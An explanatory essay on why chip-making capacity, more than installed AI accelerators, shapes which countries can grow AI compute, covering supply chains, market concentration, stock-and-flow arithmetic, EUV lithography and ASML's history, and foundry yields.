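# Chip-making capacity and who can grow AI compute

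## What does it mean for chip factories to matter more than chips?

AI systems run on specialized chips called AI accelerators. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. The computing power available to train and run AI systems is called "compute", and governments now treat it as a strategic resource. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI chips as a possible currency of economic power and compares their strategic importance to that of uranium in the nuclear age.

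A rival's data centers show what it can do with AI now, while its access to chip production shows what it could do in some years. A country may have a large installed stock, meaning the accelerators already made and in use, but no way of getting more. The production flow, meaning the compute that new accelerators add in a given period, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. At that pace, a country cut off from new chips falls behind quickly, even if it keeps all the ones it has. This is the basis for the argument that power over compute depends less on owning chips than on being able to make more of them, or having allies who can.

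### Strategic depth, and whose territory it is in

Military writers use the term "strategic depth" for the capacity to take losses and recover. In its original sense, it is the distance between the front line and the places a country must hold: its industrial core, capital and main population centers. A country with depth can give up ground, absorb the first blow and wait for the offensive to run out of strength. The Soviet Union did this in 1941. Its army fell back from occupied Poland in June to the outskirts of Moscow in December, while the authorities moved industry east of the Ural Mountains, where the factories later supplied the counterattack. Israel was nine miles wide at the narrowest point of its pre-1967 borders and had no such room, which is one reason its planners put so much emphasis on striking first.

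In compute, depth is the capacity to supply new chips, much as industry and reserves supply an army at the front. It includes the factories and their machines, the memory and materials for the chips, and the engineers who keep the production lines running. A country needs this capacity because bombing or sabotage could destroy some of its installed chips, and the rest will become outdated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. So even a country that lost no chips would need new ones within about four years to keep training the best models.

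The comparison is weaker on geography, because Soviet factories were on Soviet soil, while most of the chip-making capacity America relies on is abroad. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, by Epoch AI's count from customs and production data. But one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all leading-edge accelerators, and it makes most of them in Taiwan, roughly a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. China's position is closer to the reverse. Huawei's accelerators were only about 6% of the chips sold in 2025, but much more of their separate manufacturing chain is in China.

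Chip factories in a partner's territory still give a country strategic depth, provided the partner survives and keeps selling to it. No one can count on evacuating those factories as the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. A single machine for printing the finest circuits can weigh 165 tons, and the rest of the relocation would be harder than moving the machines.

### One accelerator, from design to data center

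Consider what it takes to make one Nvidia Blackwell GPU, a current type of accelerator.

Nvidia designs the chip but does not make it. Its engineers decide what the circuits must do, then use design software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to turn that into a physical layout. They design for a specific node, or generation of chip-making process. Nodes have names like 7 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer measures a length on the chip. Blackwell uses a "4 nm" process from TSMC's 5 nm family. Because the manufacturer supplies the technical rules for each process, Nvidia cannot simply take a design made for one company's node to another company's factory. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy institute, designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Google deployed successive generations of its TPU 15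 to 27 months apart.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC is the largest, and Samsung and Intel also offer the service. The foundry's factory is a fab. It starts from wafers, thin discs of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, which come mainly from Japanese firms such as Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. The fab builds up the circuits on each wafer in layers, by a cycle that goes roughly like this:

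- Deposition machines lay down a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material.
- The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it from a master stencil called a photomask. For the finest layers the light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm (extreme ultraviolet, or EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.
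- Developing the coating leaves gaps in it, and etching tools eat away the material under the gaps.
- Other tools implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical properties, polish the surface flat and clean it. Then the cycle starts again.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are leading suppliers of deposition and etching equipment, and KLA is a leading supplier of instruments for detecting defects. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an OECD finding that chip production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. During the pandemic-era chip shortage, a director of the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote on the trade site EMSNow that making a finished wafer takes 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

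A finished wafer holds dozens of working accelerator dies (individual pieces of silicon) and some that do not work. The share that works is called the yield. A higher yield lowers the cost of each working die, because a wafer costs the same to process however many it produces. Epoch AI estimates that cost at about $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks.

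For AI work, the processor needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The next stage of production can't begin until the stacks are on hand, so Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator draws on the HBM supply about eight weeks before it is sold, with a possible range of 8 to 16 weeks.

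That next stage is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a single accelerator, whereas ordinary packaging mostly protects a chip from damage. TSMC does this too, with a process called CoWoS that mounts the dies side by side on a slice of silicon containing the wiring between them. A failed attempt can ruin a working processor and several expensive stacks of memory. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks.

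Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron then build the accelerators into servers, and a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google installs them. How long this takes depends largely on whether the site has electricity. Nvidia warns investors in its *2026 Annual Report* that expanding energy capacity is a multi-year process.

The manufacturing stages add up to 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to tested accelerator, or roughly five to seven months, on an existing production line. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that a fab for cutting-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars and needs hard-to-copy know-how to reach yields that make economic sense. When analysts asked TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, in April 2026 about Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs, Wei replied that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two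 to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", as quoted by SemiWiki, an industry site.

Much of the chip supply of 2028 therefore depends on decisions that companies have already made. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed new 3 nm capacity due to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. There is some slack, because TSMC is also converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. But conversion reduces 5 nm capacity, and TSMC can convert only a limited number of tools.

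### Three claims that people run together

People who say that chip factories matter more than chips may mean any of the following:

1. Production limits growth. The world would have more compute if it could make more chips.
2. Few actors control production.
3. Whoever controls that production, or destroys it, wins in the long run.

These need different evidence, and someone could accept the first two and reject the last.

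Chip production does seem to limit the growth of AI compute at the moment, at least for the world as a whole. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that TSMC's fabs were running at 96.6% of capacity and that the company had raised its capital spending for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, which suggests it doesn't expect its factories to sit idle. Still, full fabs show only that customers want more wafers than they can get. More fabs would not help if power for data centers ran short first, because the extra accelerators would sit in warehouses.

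The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes chip constraints as significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030. Current growth would mean training runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by then, and the report considers 100,000 times technically possible. In the near term, big developers can also keep growing during a worldwide shortage by taking a larger share of existing chips, which leaves fewer for others. A country with a fixed supply of chips can do well by concentrating them if national power depends on training one very large model, but the total supply matters more if power depends on how many AI agents can work across an economy at once. Hendrycks and colleagues expect both the quality of the systems and the number of chips to matter.

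Control is more concentrated in chip production than in cloud computing or frontier AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Usage of frontier AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below that threshold. HBM scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, the amount a single firm with 90% of the market would contribute to the index, and leading-edge lithography scores 10,000.

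Those numbers are strong evidence that production is concentrated, but not that anyone controls all of it. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea makes most of the memory, and the United States has the chip designers and makes much of the equipment. Each needs the others, and ASML itself depends on outside suppliers of lasers and optics. Marciniak calls the result "asymmetric interdependence", which in practice means that several parties could stop production but none could continue it alone.

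The few suppliers that control chokepoints such as EUV lithography can stop chip production, and losing them halts output until someone builds a substitute. Even a cheap chemical can leave a chip unfinished if it is missing. Akimitsu argues that the danger at a chokepoint is losing the input altogether, since a higher price for an input that makes up a small share of the final cost barely changes the price of the product.

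Controlling or destroying the factories wins a long competition only if several further conditions hold. The competition has to last long enough for new chips to outweigh those already installed. A new fab takes three to five years, so if AI built on existing chips decided the competition sooner, the side with the better factories would not have time to use them. The losing side must also fail to build a substitute. Marciniak expects chokepoint power to fade because substitutes do get built over time. Export restrictions and supply shocks hurt immediately because nobody can approve alternative suppliers quickly, but over a longer period they also push governments to stockpile, fund research and build parallel industries.

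A captured fab is useful only if the captor can run it, which requires foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals that may stop arriving. Destroying a fab cuts off everyone who was buying its chips, and in Taiwan's case the United States might well lose the most at first. The idea that this shared dependence deters an attack on the island is known as the silicon shield. Whether destruction favors China would then depend on what each side could still make elsewhere and how fast it could rebuild.

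The case for building fabs at home requires much weaker assumptions than this. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make high-end AI chips domestically so that its supply does not depend on what happens in Taiwan. Their argument requires only that chips are scarce, that few places make them, and that one of those places might be lost.

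## When does production outweigh the chips already installed?

A country's compute next year is whatever survives of this year's chips plus whatever it adds. As a formula:

*next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + new production*

The retirement rate is the share of the stock that breaks or that owners switch off in a year. New production means the new chips that reach the country, wherever they were made. All these quantities are measured in compute rather than number of chips, because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones.

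How much the last term matters depends mostly on growth. Suppose world production grows 2.5-fold every year and no chip ever retires. After a few years, the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. Last year's stock is then 1/2.5, or 40%, of today's, so 60% of today's stock is less than a year old. The stock of two years ago is 1/2.5², or 16%, of today's, so 84% is less than two years old. If 10% of chips retire each year, these shares rise to 64% and 87%. At this pace the stock doubles in about nine months, so the next nine months of production will match everything in use today.

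Few industries are like this. If output grew 5% a year and nothing wore out, only about 5% of the stock would be less than a year old, and losing a year's production would hardly matter.

### How much compute there is

The usual unit of AI compute is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the performance of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts other chips by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. A chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

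Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock tripled during that year, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old, slightly more than the steady-growth calculation gives. Additions are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

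If additions in 2026 were again 2.5 times those of the year before, the total would pass 50 million H100e by the end of December, though this is an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in its third fiscal quarter this year, twice as much as in the quarter before.

Even the chip counts are estimates, because chip companies seldom publish how many accelerators they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by splitting each company's revenue among its chip models and dividing by estimated prices. For Google, it uses Broadcom's earnings and a model of what a TPU costs to make. Amazon's numbers come mainly from the size of its data centers, and Huawei's from outside analysts. Most of the 90% ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central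 estimate. The database leaves out smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

A chip that has been sold may not be running yet. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The national shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, are based on customs and production data and show where chips are, not who uses them. Chinese companies can rent compute in other countries, and Epoch AI notes that current US export controls generally permit this. Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That puts China's total at about 2 million H100e at the median and nearly 3 million at the top of the range.

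### What if the larger side gets no new chips?

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. Side A starts with 72 units of compute and gets no new chips. Side B starts with 10 units, makes 3 in the first year and doubles its output every year after that. Both retire 10% of their stock a year.

| End of year | A's stock | B's output that year | B's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 72.0 | – | 10.0 |
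| 1 | 64.8 | 3 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 6 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 12 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 47.2 | 24 | 48.4 |

B is far behind for most of the period, with less than a third of A's stock after two years. It overtakes A at the end of year four, by about one unit. Half of B's compute is then less than a year old.

The starting stocks are the American and Chinese shares, and 3 units is close to what Huawei's 2025 output would be on the same scale, going by the 530,000 H100e that You and colleagues estimate. But the United States still gets new chips, and B's yearly doubling is an assumption. The result is also sensitive to some of the inputs:

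| Change to the example | B overtakes A in |
|---|---|
| B's output grows 3-fold a year | Year 4 |
| B's output grows 1.5-fold a year | Year 6 |
| B's output stays at 3 units a year | Year 11 |
| B's output starts at 1 unit and doubles yearly | Year 6 |
| Neither side retires any chips | Year 5 |
| Both sides retire 20% a year | Year 4 |
| A still gets 10 units a year | Year 5 |

Slow growth delays B a lot. Growth faster than doubling saves B less than a year, although B would have 121 units to A's 47 by the end of year four. The retirement rate matters less because retirement shrinks both stocks. It still slightly favors B, whose chips are newer and have been through fewer rounds of retirement.

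In the last row, the embargo leaks and A still gets ten units a year. That is less than a seventh of A's starting stock and gives A only one more year, so A would need a supply that grows.

### How long accelerators last

The 10% retirement rate is a guess, because good data on accelerator lifetimes are scarce. Some of the best public evidence on breakdowns is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), which describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory interrupted it another 72 times. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, the fleet would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. A restart or repair could presumably fix some of the faults, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower. But the chips were nearly new, and 54 days of data are little help in estimating how often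 they would fail in their fifth year.

Companies assume longer lives in their accounts, but those are judgments about value. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years. In the same month, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, and gave the pace of AI development as a reason. An owner who writes a server off over five years books a fifth of its cost as an expense each year, but the server may keep running at full speed until its owner retires it.

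Most accelerators lose their importance well before they break. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, made up 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later. Ampere's total computing power rose slightly over those two years, but Nvidia sold far more of the next generation, Hopper.

Owners have a reason to scrap chips that still work, because old chips take up electricity and space. According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needs about 1.4 times the power of an H100 once installed and delivers about 2.5 times the compute. A data center with a fixed power supply could therefore get around 75% more compute by replacing its H100s with GB200s.

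That reason disappears when there are no replacements to buy. Rental prices show how much a chip's value depends on supply. A one-year lease on an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, when newer and more plentiful chips were arriving. Demand then exceeded supply, and GPU rental prices overall rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

A blockaded country would probably keep nearly everything running and strip broken servers for parts. The example gives both sides the same retirement rate, so it somewhat understates how long A would stay ahead. If A retired only 5% a year while B retired 10%, B would overtake A in year five.

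### If the contest ends within two years

All this assumes that the contest lasts long enough for new factories to matter, and it may not. Suppose an advance in AI within the next year or two gives whoever reaches it first a lasting advantage, for example by automating AI research or defeating an opponent's cyber defenses. A would have more than five times B's compute at the end of the first year and three and a half times at the end of the second. Although B's output would be doubling, it would be worth very little because most of it would come too late.

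The crossing point at year four overstates B's position. Training and research use compute over time, so the total computing each side has done matters as well as how much compute it has at a given time. Over the first four years A could do about 2.8 times as much computing as B, and B's running total would not catch up until year seven.

Delays in delivery help A too. A country whose supply stopped tomorrow would still have chips in crates and in unfinished data centers. At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100e of compute worldwide had been sold but was not yet running. Bringing it online would raise the operating stock by a quarter to two thirds with no further sales.

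I don't see a way around this objection for someone who is confident that the decisive period is that short.

 It has less force against anyone who is unsure, for two reasons.

Continued production also matters over a single year. At 2.5-fold growth, A's 72 units would become 180 within a year, but without new chips they would fall to 65. In that case, A would still be far ahead of B, but it would have little more than a third of the compute it had planned on, and a project that needed 100 units would have to wait indefinitely.

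The other is that a temporary lead in compute decides the contest only if A can turn it into an advantage that outlasts the lead. If A builds a remarkable system in year two and B builds its equal in year five, A wins only if it uses those three years to do something B cannot reverse, such as disabling B's factories or building new ones of its own. A side that expects a short contest is therefore betting on both when the advance will come and whether its advantage will last.

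### Better software and better chips

Better software complicates the count because it lets the same chips do more useful work each year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 15,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in roughly 100 days. China has about 2 million H100e, more than a hundred times that capacity.

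So a country that knows how to train one model of this kind can do it without a growing supply of chips. But AI companies also need compute to run experiments and serve users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as there was in all of China. Kaplan gives a lot of weight to algorithms, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

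In the example, software multiplies each side's stock. If both sides make the same improvements, B still overtakes A in year four. If A's software is always twice as efficient as B's, B needs until year five. If A's advantage instead grew 1.5-fold every year, B would not overtake until year nine. That growth would be hard to sustain, because ideas spread through publications, departing employees and theft, and A would have to keep out-researching B with fewer chips each year.

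Other efficiency gains come only with new hardware, so a blockaded country could not get them from the chips it already has. The H100e measure counts only arithmetic, but running a large model also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that takes these into account. It finds that agentic inference capacity, meaning the capacity to run models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, about 78% of it would be less than a year old, compared with 60% in the earlier calculation. For a country that wants to run large numbers of AI agents, counting H100e therefore understates how quickly an old stock of chips falls behind.

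Such gains could reduce the need for chips or make each chip worth more. A buyer with a fixed task will then need fewer chips, but one who can always find more work for AI will want to buy more.

The market evidence so far fits the second case. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell more than tenfold at a given level of performance, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If efficiency were replacing chips, the price of GPU time should have fallen too. Instead it rose 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This evidence comes from commercial customers, and a government with one narrow military use for AI might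 behave differently.

### Power and money

New chips add to the usable stock only if there is electricity to run them. The accelerators in Epoch AI's database in January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, and a data center typically needs about twice as much power as its chips.

At the start of 2026, TSMC's Wei thought that chips were a tighter limit than power. In remarks in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Wei said that when asked about power, the cloud companies answered that they had begun planning for it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Customers who want more wafers have a reason to tell TSMC this, but Wei had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no serious shortage.

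Chip production would still matter during a power shortage, because an operator who cannot get more electricity can still get more compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, such as H100s with GB200s. Growth would be slower, and owners would retire working chips sooner. A country with plenty of spare power could run old, inefficient chips for longer and would need the newest ones less.

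Money may run short before either. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow, but they can't keep increasing their borrowing forever. Epoch AI doubts that compute can keep growing at its recent pace for long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of installed compute would keep growing for years, because existing fabs would keep producing chips and each generation offers more compute for the price.

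Slower growth would make the installed chips count for more. If production grew 1.5-fold a year, only a third of the stock would be less than a year old, and the world would need about 20 months instead of nine to make as much compute as it already had.

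## Why can so few firms make the most advanced chips?

Chip production can grow only as fast as the companies that know how to make chips, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make them at the newest nodes. All three buy their most important machines from ASML, which has no competitor in EUV lithography because the technology took decades to get working and everyone else gave up. TSMC leads Samsung and Intel, which own the same machines, largely because its engineers have learned from making huge numbers of chips for other companies.

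### How fine a line light can print

The circuits on a chip can be no finer than the pattern that a lithography machine can print. ASML gives the limit as:

*smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, such as the light-sensitive coating and the angle at which light reaches the photomask. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25.

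That floor exists because a photomask's fine pattern splits light into several beams. The finer the pattern, the further apart the beams spread, and the lens has to collect at least two of them to reproduce the pattern on the wafer. For the finest pattern it can reproduce, those two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens. They meet on the wafer and form stripes that repeat every wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture). Each repeat contains one line and one gap of equal width, so the narrowest line is wavelength ÷ (4 × numerical aperture) wide.

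Before EUV, the best machines used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. An aperture above 1 is impossible in air, so in 2003 ASML developed a way to send the light through water between the lens and the wafer. This technique, immersion DUV, raised the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33, or 0.55 in the newer "High-NA" model, but their light has a wavelength 14 times shorter.

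| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Resolution in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

The practical resolution figures come from ASML's *Light & lasers* and *EUV lithography systems*. They are real lengths and node names are not, so a machine with a resolution of 13 nm can make "3 nm" chips. Immersion DUV is within about 6% of its theoretical limit, so improving it further would gain almost nothing. EUV machines are still 25 to 30% above their limit.

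### Printing finer lines with more exposures

A fab can get below the limit of immersion DUV by printing a layer in several passes. For example, a design may need lines that repeat every 40 nm, but the smallest repeat a single exposure can print is 76 nm, a 38 nm line and a 38 nm gap. The fab prints every second line, 80 nm apart, then coats the wafer again and uses another mask to print the lines in between. In a variant of this method, the fab deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and keeps only the film. This doubles the number of lines without a second exposure but needs extra deposition and etching.

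*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. Each additional step requires more coating, developing and usually etching, so the wafer spends longer in the fab.

Printing a layer's lines in two sets also brings alignment errors. If the second set lands 3 nm to one side, the 20 nm gaps between lines alternate between 17 nm and 23 nm, and the narrow ones may let current leak across. The next layer up has to line up with both sets.

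Every step can also ruin a chip. If each lithography step spoiled 0.5% of the chips (an assumed rate), 96% would survive nine steps and 84% would survive 34.

These costs rise gradually, so there is no single node at which DUV stops working. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018, a year before the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale. Chipmakers can go further without EUV, but Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* mentions much longer production times and doubts about whether yields are good enough for volume production. EUV eventually requires multiple exposures too. Intel found that High-NA machines could replace three exposures with one, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*.

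### Inside an EUV machine

EUV is difficult because it is hard to make enough of the light and then not lose it. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 microns across, through a vacuum at 70 meters a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one vaporizes it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML's machines repeat this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets fly only 1.4 mm apart.

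Air and glass absorb the extreme ultraviolet light used to make the most advanced chips, so the machine has to keep the light's whole path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, and its surface is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. ASML calculates that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall.

Even these mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. The blogger manishklach, in *Inside ASML*, counts 11 of them, so only about 2% of the light is left after the last mirror. The light source therefore has to be very powerful, which is why it was the last big problem that engineers solved.

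The photomask is a mirror too. Light reflected off it carries the pattern, and more mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The wafer lies on a stage that moves in step with the mask, so the image sweeps across one part of the wafer after another. The machine has two stages, so it can measure one wafer while it prints another. The light also warms the optics, which would blur the pattern, so small motors keep correcting the mirrors' positions. The NXE:3800E, which ASML has shipped since 2024, prints 195 wafers an hour, keeps patterns aligned to within 1.1 nm and costs about $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

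### How ASML became the only seller

Much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light took place in Japan and the United States. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented an image made with this light, and the audience seemed unwilling to believe it. American national laboratories took up the idea, but in the mid-1990s the Department of Energy stopped funding the program. Intel kept the researchers together and in 1997 led the founding of a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories. In return, Intel got access to more than 100 researchers and the rights to the resulting intellectual property.

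The US government saw the Japanese chip industry as a threat, so it would not let the consortium license its technology to Nikon and Canon, then the leading sellers of lithography machines. The government accepted ASML, which joined in 1999 after promising to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. The consortium's former head later wrote that keeping the Japanese companies out had prevented "a robust competitive environment", as VerWey recounts.

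In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the candidates to replace DUV, and Nikon spent years on a rival method that used electron beams. Canon dropped EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. By then costs had risen sharply. In 2001 ASML and Nikon had quoted prices of $15 million to $20 million per machine, but the first pre-production machine ASML shipped, in 2010, cost $120 million.

ASML was also running short of cash, and its customers rescued the project. In 2012 Intel committed $4 billion to ASML shares and research, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. Later that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, a San Diego company developing the light source. ASML, Cymer and the German laser maker Trumpf finally got the source bright enough. TSMC started commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 23 years after the consortium began. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion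 on EUV research over 17 years.

A competitor would have to replace ASML's suppliers too. ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself. It relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The mirrors come from a Zeiss subsidiary that is 24.9% owned by ASML and works exclusively with it. ASML's contracts also forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

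Nikon might have become a second seller of EUV machines if it had been allowed into the consortium, but the immersion DUV market suggests that this wouldn't have mattered much. Nikon makes immersion DUV machines, and ASML still has 98.7% of that market. Chipmakers bought only tens of EUV machines a year in the early years of sales, which is very little revenue to support two development programs of this size. A government that cannot buy from ASML, such as China's, still has a reason to pay for a second program.

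### Why the same machines give different results

Intel put more money into EUV than any other chipmaker and was first in line for High-NA. According to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025), ASML had installed five High-NA machines for research by July 2025, two of them at Intel, and its first production model was almost certainly going to Intel too. Yet Nvidia, Apple and most other chip designers have TSMC make their best chips.

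One reason is yield. In the simplest model, tiny defects fall at random on the wafer and a single one is enough to ruin a chip. The share of chips that escape is then:

*yield = e^(−defect density × chip area)*

Here e is about 2.718, the defect density is the average number of defects per square centimeter, and multiplying it by the chip's area gives the average number of defects per chip. Because the area is in the exponent, large chips suffer far more than small ones. AI accelerators use some of the largest dies that a lithography machine can print, around 8 cm². About 65 of them fit on a wafer. Foundries seldom publish their defect densities, so the two in this table are assumptions:

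| | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | 90% | 74% |
| Yield of an 8 cm² accelerator die | 45% | 9% |
| Working accelerator dies per wafer | 29 | 6 |
| Wafer cost per working die | $640 | $3,100 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer. Real yields are better than this, because defects tend to cluster on the same few chips and because designers include spare circuits so they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. With real yields, the gap between the two columns would be smaller but still large.

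The fab with more defects needs almost five times as many wafers, and therefore almost five times as much machine capacity, to produce the same number of accelerators. For a country trying to add compute, this has the same effect as owning a much smaller fab. The extra cost is a smaller problem, because accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and a buyer desperate for chips could easily pay another $2,500 for the die.

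### What engineers learn by making chips

A new process starts with many defects, and engineers reduce them by working out which of a thousand or more steps causes each kind. This is hard because the fault may have occurred weeks earlier in production. A broken connection could come from the lithography machine, from an etching tool that has drifted slightly, or from two steps that are each within their tolerances but don't work together. AI Futures Project says that less experienced Chinese chipmakers may lack the skill to tell a lithography fault from a fault elsewhere.

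Making more chips helps a firm because its engineers get more examples of rare faults to study. TSMC has raised its target for 3 nm capacity to 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC. If all those wafers held large accelerator dies, a fault that hit one die in a million would turn up about 11 times a month. On a pilot line running 1,000 wafers a month, the same fault would turn up about once every 15 months.

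Much of this knowledge is tacit, which means people have it but can't fully write it down. It is also spread across several companies. ASML keeps its own engineers in its customers' fabs. They solve about 95% of problems on site, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and call in specialists on particular parts of the machine when they get stuck. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team".

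Engineers can take tacit knowledge with them when they change firms. Liang Mong Song left TSMC for Samsung and later joined SMIC, China's largest foundry, and AI Futures Project credits him and the engineers he brought with him with turning SMIC into a global player. This is good evidence that experienced staff can save a trailing firm years of work, but they may not be enough, since SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines, is still at 7 nm.

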